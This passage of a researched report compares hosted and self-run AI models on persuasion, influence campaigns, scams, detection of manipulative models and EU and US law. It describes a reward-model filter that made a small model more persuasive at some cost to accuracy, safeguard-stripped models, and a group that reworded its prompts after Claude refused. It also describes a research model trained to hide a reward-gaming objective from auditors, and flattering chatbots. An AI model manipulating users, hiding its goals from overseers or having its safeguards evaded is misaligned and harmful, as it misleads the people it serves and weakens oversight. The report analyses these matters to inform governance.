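OpenRouter's records cover both open and closed models, but only when they run on company servers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used these records to track millions of anonymous accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. Records like these can show whether someone comes back to a model.

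But people can return to a model without depending on it. Many of OpenRouter's customers are developers, who may return because a model is cheap or writes good code, and whose software may send requests without anyone chatting. The average account also used more than five models, so many people who stopped using one may have moved to another.

The records show even less about people who run models at home. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that closed models from outside China handled about 70% of its traffic on average. Much of the rest went to open-weight models, but those ran on company servers too. If a user downloaded an open model and talked to it at home every night instead, OpenRouter's records would show only that their requests had stopped.

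## Self-run models used to influence other people

People who run their own model can read its system prompt, refuse its updates and keep engagement metrics away from it, but this protects only them. Someone who uses a local model to write to other people becomes its operator, and the readers can't see its instructions, just as the airline customer never saw the sponsorship instructions. The operator can also adjust the model to get better at a chosen goal, such as changing readers' political opinions.

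### Making a small model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such adjustment can go in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

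One of the models was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on an ordinary laptop. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive, much as Chai's app filtered replies for engagement. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much computing power to pre-train.

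A company can limit what its largest model will do for propagandists, but this result suggests they may not need a model that large. However, the result may not hold for models run on a laptop, for two reasons.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, so Llama depended on a closed model to choose its replies, and OpenAI could have cut off access. Someone who wanted to work entirely offline would have to train an open reward model and find data on how thousands of conversations had changed people's opinions. Chai's small reward models worked for engagement, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether a small one can predict persuasion.

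The second is that the researchers had tuned this Llama for conversation themselves, using 100,000 general-purpose dialogues. The same filtering added only 0.6 points on average to models that their developers had tuned, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The arithmetic for choosing a favourite among ten fine-tunes helps to explain the difference. For the best of 12 replies, it gives an average gain per reply of

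gain = 1.63 × ρ × σ

Here σ is how much the replies vary in persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers' training makes a model's replies more alike, which would reduce σ and therefore the gain from filtering. If they are right, someone who downloaded Meta's own chat version of Llama might gain less than three points.

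The table compares the filter with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra opinion change, in points |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Filtering replies from Llama 3.1 (8 and 405 billion parameters) | 2.3 |
| Telling a model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
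| Filtering replies from developer-tuned models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |

Each method of personalization added less than one point, even when the model knew the person's age, education, party and initial reasons for their opinion. A company with years of data about its users would therefore have had little advantage in these conversations over someone running a model on a laptop without that data.

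### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and about 81% of all the claims were accurate. But changes that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. Filtering reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

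Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive model, instructions and filtering changed opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. These conversations contained about 22 factual claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

These models do not seem to persuade by lying. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims. Still, a reader can't check 22 claims during a short chat. A filter that scores replies only by opinion change also does not screen out false claims, so it can favor replies that misrepresent the evidence even if the operator never asked for that.

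### Newer models and real audiences

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models, all closed, on 19,145 people. Participants discussed either the US minimum wage or college tuition fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, conversations with a model raised support for lower tuition fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The second experiment compared four models, pooling the results across both issues.

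| Model | Increase in people taking the model's side, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

These figures count people who changed sides, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' average shifts on a 100-point scale. The pooled figures are also imprecise, although the order was the same on both issues. Chen and colleagues could not confirm that asking a model for facts generally makes it more persuasive. The instruction did so for Claude but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. An operator can't assume that a technique that works on one model will work on another, including a local one.

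The closed models refused to persuade in only one conversation across both experiments, so running a model locally avoids very few refusals for ordinary political argument. It matters more for campaigns that use false identities or fabricated evidence, because providers try to detect and stop them.

Laboratory conversations also leave out the hardest part of a campaign, which is getting people to pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average. The participants seem to have found the discussion interesting, but they had already agreed to take a survey. Few people may want a long political argument with a machine outside a survey. A substantial share of GPT-4o's effect, 36% to 42%, remained a month later, but a campaign would first have to get people to talk to the model.

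A Russian propaganda operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much an account's audience matters. The operation used a single prompt to generate a batch of posts for X. The most successful post got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827. A more persuasive model would have done little for the second account. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta leaves open whether such campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can make them larger and better written.

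### A propaganda network with its own models

CopyCop, a covert Russian network that publishes fake local news sites, is the clearest documented case of an influence campaign running its own models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 sites that the network had set up that year by September. The sites target readers in countries including the United States, France, Germany and Canada.

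Recorded Future concludes that the CopyCop network very likely runs modified versions of Llama 3 8B on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for. Some published articles still contained comments the model had generated, such as a request for clearer formatting instructions. The network's likely operator, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, said in an interview that he did not rely on commercial AI services. He had complained that Western models were biased against Russian views and had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on.

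Anyone with the weights can remove an open model's safeguards, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that models modified this way comply with unsafe requests far more often. But removing the safeguards can also make a model worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this may explain the comments left in CopyCop's articles.

CopyCop's models are about the same size as the one Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive, but they do a simpler job, mainly rewriting real news so that the fake sites look active. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only recycled stories. CopyCop's most successful material is targeted false stories, often with forged videos or interviews with fake whistleblowers, which friendly influencers then spread. The case shows that a small local model can supply a campaign with cheap text, but not that anyone has used one to change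 minds through conversation on a large scale.

### What a provider can see and stop

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar network that a French advertising agency ran on Claude. The agency used it to rewrite real news for fake local outlets and changed the network's political slant to suit whoever was paying.

| | Agency's network, on Claude | CopyCop, on its own servers |
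|---|---|---|
| Size | About 70 sites and at least 8,913 articles | More than 300 sites |
| How investigators linked the sites | One Claude account and shared web hosting | Web hosting, site registrations and similar content |
| Action against use of the model | Anthropic banned the account and the organisation | None available to Meta |
| Audience | Little engagement from real people | Often high engagement, with help from influencers |

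The difference in audience probably has more to do with CopyCop's influencers than with where its models run. The important difference is what an investigator can do. Anthropic could read the agency's instructions, trace the sites to one customer and stop that customer from using Claude. It also gave other companies details that could help them find the rest of the network. Recorded Future had to investigate from the outside, and even after it identified the models, nobody could switch them off.

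A provider can also refuse individual requests. Claude refused several requests from a company selling election manipulation in Malaysia, including after it recognized one document as political defamation. The company reworded its requests and kept using Claude until Anthropic removed its account.

Providers miss influence operations too. Anthropic found one pro-Russian network in the Central African Republic only after outside researchers sent a tip. Iranian propagandists got around a block on their country by using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They were easier to identify because they told Claude where they worked. If they had used a local model, that conversation would have stayed private.

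### When a campaign moves elsewhere

A ban stops a campaign only if the people behind it can't find another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had shut down to someone OpenAI had banned the year before. That person had moved to another hosted service, where Anthropic could catch them. If they had switched to an open model on their own server, no provider could have banned them again.

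In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also submitted other documents describing local use of the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this use or determine which model, if any, had replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi campaign.

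OpenAI knows about the local models only because the user also used ChatGPT for the paperwork. An earlier case came to light in much the same way. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), people using ChatGPT to debug code for a surveillance project also mentioned DeepSeek and Llama 3.1. Most of the campaigns in the two companies' reports ran on hosted services, including the Russian and Iranian ones described in Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). A more careful group that used only local models would not appear in these reports, so they can't show how common self-hosted campaigns are.

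Running a model locally doesn't hide a campaign from the platforms where it publishes. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. The surviving posts that OpenAI found had almost no audience, and the most popular video had four views. Investigators can still trace websites, fake accounts and payments, and whoever runs the campaign may be legally liable.

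### Scams

A scammer needs only a few victims, so a small audience is less of an obstacle. OpenAI banned a group, probably based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Its social media adverts led to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers later took over the conversation, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims for ever larger payments. The group's records suggest it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this.

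OpenAI could read those records because the scammers had used ChatGPT to write them. It could also cut off the receptionist, which ran through its API. Neither would be possible if the same chatbot ran on the scammers' own computer.

Sellers of criminal AI tools can already choose between hosted models and ones they run themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) notes that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on open models without safeguards. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* compares tools built on Grok, which xAI hosts, with others built on the open-weight Mixtral. xAI could look for the tools' system prompts and revoke the sellers' access, although they might return with new accounts. Mixtral's developer can't cut off sellers who run the model themselves.

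## Who finds a manipulative model and whether a correction reaches its users

Mixtral's developer can't cut off criminals who run its model and can't send a correction to its other users. If a chatbot takes its user's side in every quarrel, fixing it requires someone to notice the problem, trace the cause, tell other people, make a better version and get it onto the machines that run the faulty one.

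| Step | Closed hosted service | Open weights, run by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | The company can read logs and complaints from all its users | Users see only their own conversations, and the developer sees none |
| Someone traces the cause | The company has the training records; outsiders have only the replies | Anyone can study the weights, but the training data is usually secret |
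| Someone publishes the finding | Outsiders can publish test results; the company decides what else to reveal | Anyone can publish, and others can repeat the test on the same file |
| Someone makes a fix | Only the company can | Anyone with the skill and equipment can |
| The fix reaches the copies in use | The company replaces every copy at once | Each user has to hear about it and install it |

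Open weights help most with tracing, publishing and fixing. A hosted company has the advantage in noticing a fault and delivering the correction.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Individuals are bad at spotting manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chat assistant scripted to manipulate them at ten points. They could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time.

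A large number of users can make up for this. If each of n users has a probability p of noticing a fault and reporting it, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting manipulation, a fine-tune with 150 users has about a 1.5% chance of producing any reports, while a service with 100 million users can expect about 10,000. Reports on that scale made GPT-4o's flattery a public embarrassment within days. The larger service's advantage shrinks if its model manipulates only a few people, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did.

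A popular local model may have many users too, but their complaints don't arrive in one place. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of open models, unlike providers of closed ones, often have no practical way to monitor what happens after release.

Users discuss models on Hugging Face mostly to get them working. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models. They found 137 about access and licensing, 121 about running or deploying a model, and four about bias or content moderation. These counts probably understate users' interest in how models behave, because the researchers left out models whose discussions were mainly political or non-technical, and half the threads concerned models that handle images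 or other media. Still, someone reading these forums for early warnings of flattery would find little.

### Whether many people actually look

Supporters of open weights often borrow an argument from open-source software, where a bug is easier to find because anyone can read the code. Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it without permission and publish the result. Others can check the result on an identical file, which the developer can't change during testing.

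All of this is possible, but someone has to do it. Nobody can detect flattery by reading a model's billions of weights, so testers have to run experiments on the model. They can also do much of this testing on closed models through an API, as Klem and Peters did.

Nobody seems to have counted how many popular fine-tunes have had their behaviour independently tested. The closest thing to a count is in *Safety Direction Adapter*, for which Han and Takahashi (2026) searched Hugging Face for models derived from a few widely used base models.

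| Base models | Derivatives found | Cards that document any safety aim or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Four with 1 to 2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 147 (5.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 324 (9.7%) |

The counts are approximate because a keyword filter discarded many of the cards before a language model judged the rest. They are also generous as a measure of safety testing, since a card that mentions safety may not report any test. If a card said that the maker had removed the model's refusals, the researchers counted even that as a safety note in their detailed list.

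Han and Takahashi then tested 19 derivatives and describe such broad audits as uncommon. One derivative, trained on a content-safety dataset and documented as such, scored 14.2 points worse than the original model at resisting harmful requests. Another, whose model card had no safety note, scored 6.2 points better. Even they did not test these models for manipulation, since their benchmarks covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability.

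Popular models aren't necessarily better documented. Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found safety-related fields in 75.2% of them. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance information a card contained. Many cards contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe how the model had been tested.

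People who download a fine-tune don't pay for tests, so the money comes from institutions with their own reasons to study models. Han and Takahashi work at a Japanese state research institute, and other tests come from universities, AI companies and Hugging Face itself. These testers mostly choose well-known models, which makes sense because testing those benefits more people. So the argument that many people inspect open weights is fairly strong for a major developer's release but weak for a hobbyist's fine-tune.

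### What the hosting sites check

Hugging Face scans every upload, but mainly for dangerous files. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), its scanners look for known malware, model files that could run hidden commands when opened, and passwords or keys left in by mistake. Its verified badges confirm an organisation's identity and don't certify that a model is safe. Of the four other sites in the study, three had no documented automatic scanning and one relied on human reviewers.

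These scanners don't test the model's replies, so a file that contains only weights can pass every check even if the model flatters its user in every reply.

Hugging Face also has content rules, which it seems to enforce unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Removing safeguards alone doesn't break the rules, but designing a model to write malicious code does. In early October, Hugging Face took down a model advertised for "offensive cyber" but did not explain why others marketed for similar purposes stayed up.

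That dispute concerned hacking, where makers often advertise what their models are for. The maker of a fine-tune that encourages dependence would more likely describe it as a caring companion, and moderators would have no reason to look at it more closely.

### What open inspection has produced

Hugging Face researchers also built a test that does examine how models treat people. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used Reddit posts about AI companions to define 31 companionship-related behaviours, then had three open models turn the definitions into 368 messages. In one message, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. The open-weight model Qwen-3 then grades each reply for traits that deepen attachment, such as flattery or claims to human feelings, and for traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting that the user talk to other people.

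All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, with the closed models o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Gemma-3 and Phi-4 are both open-weight, so self-hosters who want less emotional attachment have some evidence for choosing between them. That evidence is limited because each model gave only one reply per message and one model graded all the replies.

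Other researchers can reuse the test and improve it. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA with three grading models instead of one. All three gave different grades in only about 1.6% of judgments, which suggests the grading is fairly consistent, though graders can share the same mistake.

INTIMA needs only a model's replies, but open weights matter more when a model hides what it is doing. At Anthropic, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), published on the company's alignment blog, later recreated that model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can download the recreated model and its training data, so outsiders can practise on it.

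The model's hidden objective is to get high scores from a reward model. The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing about 50 quirks that reward models supposedly score highly, such as recommending films and adding needless decimal places. Next they trained it to prefer replies with those quirks. It also began using quirks left out of this second stage, which suggests it had learned the general aim. Finally, they trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

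The concealment worked against an automated interrogator, which got almost no confessions even when the researchers told it the secret. Two less direct methods, including having the model write the user's side of the conversation, had also revealed the secret before the final training but failed afterwards.

The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activations into many simpler features. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. One feature became active when the model recommended films, added unnecessary decimals or showed several other quirks.

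But the researchers already knew the hidden objective, and the same feature also responds to ordinary technical text. They did not run a new contest, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective. The release lets people practise detecting this kind of behaviour, but it is not an example of outsiders catching a manipulative model that someone had released for actual use.

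### Weights show less than training records

The revealing feature also responded to the invented documents from the first stage of training. The researchers could find this link because they had the documents. An outsider with only the weights can learn what a model does and sometimes which part of the network is involved, but usually needs the training records to explain how the model learned the behaviour.

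A fully open model comes with those records. Yang and colleagues could show that most sycophancy appeared before preference alignment only because three developers had published their intermediate checkpoints. Most open-weight models are released without these checkpoints. Chae and colleagues add that developers rarely disclose in a standard way when a model was trained on another model's outputs, so behavior inherited from another company's chatbot may look like the developer's own choice.

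A closed company has the records but decides what to share. OpenAI explained which changes probably made GPT-4o flattering, but outsiders couldn't test this explanation. OpenAI also disclosed that some expert testers had found the model slightly off before launch. Reporters learned other details from employees, including that staff had discussed the model's sycophancy in a Slack channel.

### Recalling a model that people already have

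In April 2024 Microsoft released the open-weight model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because staff had missed a required toxicity test, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Companies and hobbyists kept using the copies. The hosting company OctoAI still offered the model after the withdrawal, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and ran its own toxicity test, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. A customer could not have told from that name that Microsoft had withdrawn the model. In late May someone published *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024), a smaller WizardLM-2 model with altered refusal behaviour.

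Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had missed a test, not because anyone had shown the model to be harmful. Copies people had already downloaded would have been just as hard to recall if the test had found a serious fault.

Hosting sites also struggle to keep banned models off their platforms. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a coordinated effort to archive more than 5,000 image models used for sexual deepfakes and upload them to Hugging Face. The models broke the site's rules, yet some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

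*Monet* (2026), a study of image models built for harmful services, proposes that sites share the hashes of banned models and tell one another when they remove one. This would catch exact copies, but quantizing or fine-tuning a model changes its hash. A publisher's restrictions on who may download a model are also easy to avoid, because Hugging Face doesn't require fine-tunes or copies to keep them. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) suggests enforcing these restrictions automatically by checking whether models are similar. None of these measures would remove copies that people have already downloaded.

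Distributing a correction may work better than attempting a recall. Han and Takahashi built a small patch that anyone can add to a fine-tune, or remove from it, without further training. They compared a base model's activations on different kinds of prompts to find a direction associated with safe behaviour, then packaged it as an adjustment to the weights. The same patch fits many fine-tunes of that base model.

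The Llama-3.2-1B derivatives had lost an average of 4.9 points on resisting harmful requests, and the patch raised their scores by about 8.5 points. On Qwen derivatives, safety gains came with a larger increase in needless refusals or a larger drop in general ability. The researchers did not test the patch on flattery. A similar patch might work, since Yang and colleagues reduced OLMo 3's sycophancy by subtracting a direction from its activations, but each user would still have to learn about it and install it.

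### Checks a self-hoster can run

A self-hoster can start by pinning a model's version, which means telling the software to load one specific revision instead of the newest. Otherwise a file may change between tests. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* found developers confusing pinning with a separate setting that lets a model's repository run its own code.

They can then write a small set of paired prompts and run it before and after any change to the model, its system prompt or its software. One pair might describe the same quarrel from each side. Another might ask a factual question with and without the user's mistaken opinion. Comparing the answers within each pair shows how often the model changes its answer when only the user's position has changed.

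A basic test is quick. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) ran 20 harmful requests on models of up to 9 billion parameters in about two to three minutes per model. But 20 prompts can reveal only large changes. If a model gives inconsistent verdicts on a proportion r of n pairs, the smallest change that chance is unlikely to explain is roughly

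1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)/n)

If r is 40%, this is about 30 percentage points for 20 pairs and 10 points for 200. ChatGPT's app cleared both sides of a quarrel 24 points more often than its API did, so a test with 20 pairs could easily miss a difference that large. At the speed of the 20-prompt test, 200 pairs would take about an hour or less.

A self-hoster should also run every test prompt more than once, using the same settings each time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety results varied between runs of the same model, and that harmfulness rose slightly at higher randomness settings.

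A second model can also monitor the conversation as it happens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one into a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when it detects manipulation. It names the suspected tactic and prompts the user to think again. They compared different ways of using it, with 30 people in each group.

| What participants got | How often they followed the manipulative advice |
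|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings had an effect that chance was unlikely to explain. In one choice, half the people without help picked a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. The warnings did not make people better at flagging manipulation, so a watcher may help even someone who never learns to notice it alone.

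But the warnings were often wrong. In the group that could dismiss them, the watcher caught nearly nine of the ten scripted manipulations on average, but it also gave about four warnings during the other 18 replies. Some of those may have caught real manipulation that wasn't in the script. Frequent warnings could also have made people wary of everything the assistant suggested, and with longer use people might start ignoring the warnings.

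Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open-weight watcher so that people could eventually run it privately, but in the experiment it ran on their server. The watcher, Llama 3.3 70B, takes up about 35 gigabytes at four bits per weight, more than most home computers can hold alongside a chat model. A smaller watcher would first need testing on ordinary conversations, since the least accurate of the nine candidates tested raised 54 false alarms in 90 replies.

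## Which legal duties follow the model onto a private computer

A self-hoster who tests a model for flattery does voluntarily what some new laws require of companies. Each law applies to a particular party, such as the provider of an AI system, the operator of a chatbot platform or a trader who sells to consumers. When someone runs a model on their own computer, that party may be a stranger who uploaded the model file, or there may be no such party.

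### The EU's bans on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has two bans concerning manipulation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, contains the current wording. The first ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The second covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

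Both bans have demanding conditions. Under the first, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique.

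Both bans apply even if the company does not intend the distortion and it is only an effect of the system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewarded them. Williams and colleagues produced much the same result in their experiment with simulated users.

Significant harm is harder to establish. A chatbot would rarely cause it by taking its user's side in quarrels or by talking a customer into a sponsored flight for an extra $700. There is a stronger case, under the second ban, against a chatbot that promotes payday loans to someone who has just described financial trouble. That ban does not mention grief or loneliness, although a lawyer might argue that isolation is a social situation.

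### Open models, fine-tuners and private users

The AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under the bans in Article 5.

People who publish only weights may fall outside the bans for other reasons. The bans apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Placing a system on the market also means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it is free. A company that gives away a companion app meets that condition, but a hobbyist who uploads weights for fun probably does not.

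The Act explicitly exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' obligations. This exemption would not protect someone who runs a scam or an influence campaign from home. The Act also defines a recall as getting back or disabling a system that deployers have received, and its definition of a deployer leaves out personal users. Read literally, these definitions mean that a recall would not extend to the copies on personal users' computers.

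Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and CMS (2026), another law firm, reports that the July amendments left these largely unchanged. Most developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of genuinely open-source models are exempt from the first two. This exemption makes it harder for a hobbyist to learn how the base model became sycophantic.

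The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. But models that fit on a home computer mostly fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

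For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the threshold.

The same formula shows why hobbyists almost never take on a model developer's duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷, or 500,000 times less. But compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models show.

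A start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's weights and offers it under its own name is the provider of the chatbot, even if it is not the provider of the model.

### Europe's proposals on addictive design

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The Commission has since proposed two laws that deal more directly with engagement. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

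The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on November 11, 2026, would ban traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating people into staying, even if they bought nothing. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

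Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain AI interactions. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on a leaked draft, describes these interactions as involving systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people talking. The main duty would be to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category, arguing that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that the definition could equally describe books or television.

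An off switch works better for notifications than for a model's manner. A company can stop sending reminders at once, but if training has made its model clingy, the company has to change the model's instructions or use a different model. People who host their own models already control notifications and instructions, and the law would give them no new way to remove behavior that training has built into the weights.

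The other proposal, the KIDS Act of September 17, 2026, covers companions and general chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations, except for safety. They would also have to assess risks before deployment and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring.

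That exemption could apply to services with many users, because staff numbers are a poor measure of reach. Chai had 1.4 million daily users with 11 employees, although its revenue might disqualify it from the exemption. Roeingh also points out that the relevant article does not expressly address model training, which can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend.

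### Who counts as an operator in California and New York

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. A California Assembly analysis of the bill defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists exclusions for customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone devices such as voice assistants.

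*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* requires operators to tell people that the chatbot is artificial if they could reasonably be misled. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. The law does not prohibit optimizing for engagement. An earlier version would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

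A company that runs a companion app on its own closed model is clearly an operator, and so is a small company that runs one on open weights, because the legal definition does not depend on who trained the model. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, reads the definition as including any entity that deploys such a chatbot. There is usually no operator when a private user loads a model at home, because that user is not making a platform available to anyone else.

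Companies that sell companion apps which run entirely on the customer's device may be an exception. The definition does not require a server, so such a company might be an operator even though it never sees a conversation. Bass, Berry & Sims advise operators to keep logs so they can report how many people they refer to crisis services. A company that promised to keep every chat on the user's phone could not count these referrals unless it broke that promise or built a private way of counting them.

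New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Mondaq. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* says it covers both operators and providers of companions with users in the state. They must detect and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts. New York State's *New York § 1702* also requires them to state that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues.

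New York defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue. Model weights alone store nothing from one conversation to the next, so someone who only uploads a model seems to fall outside the law, even though the word "provider" sounds broad enough to include them. The law would cover both the hosted app and the small company if their software adds memory, while the private user would again have no operator.

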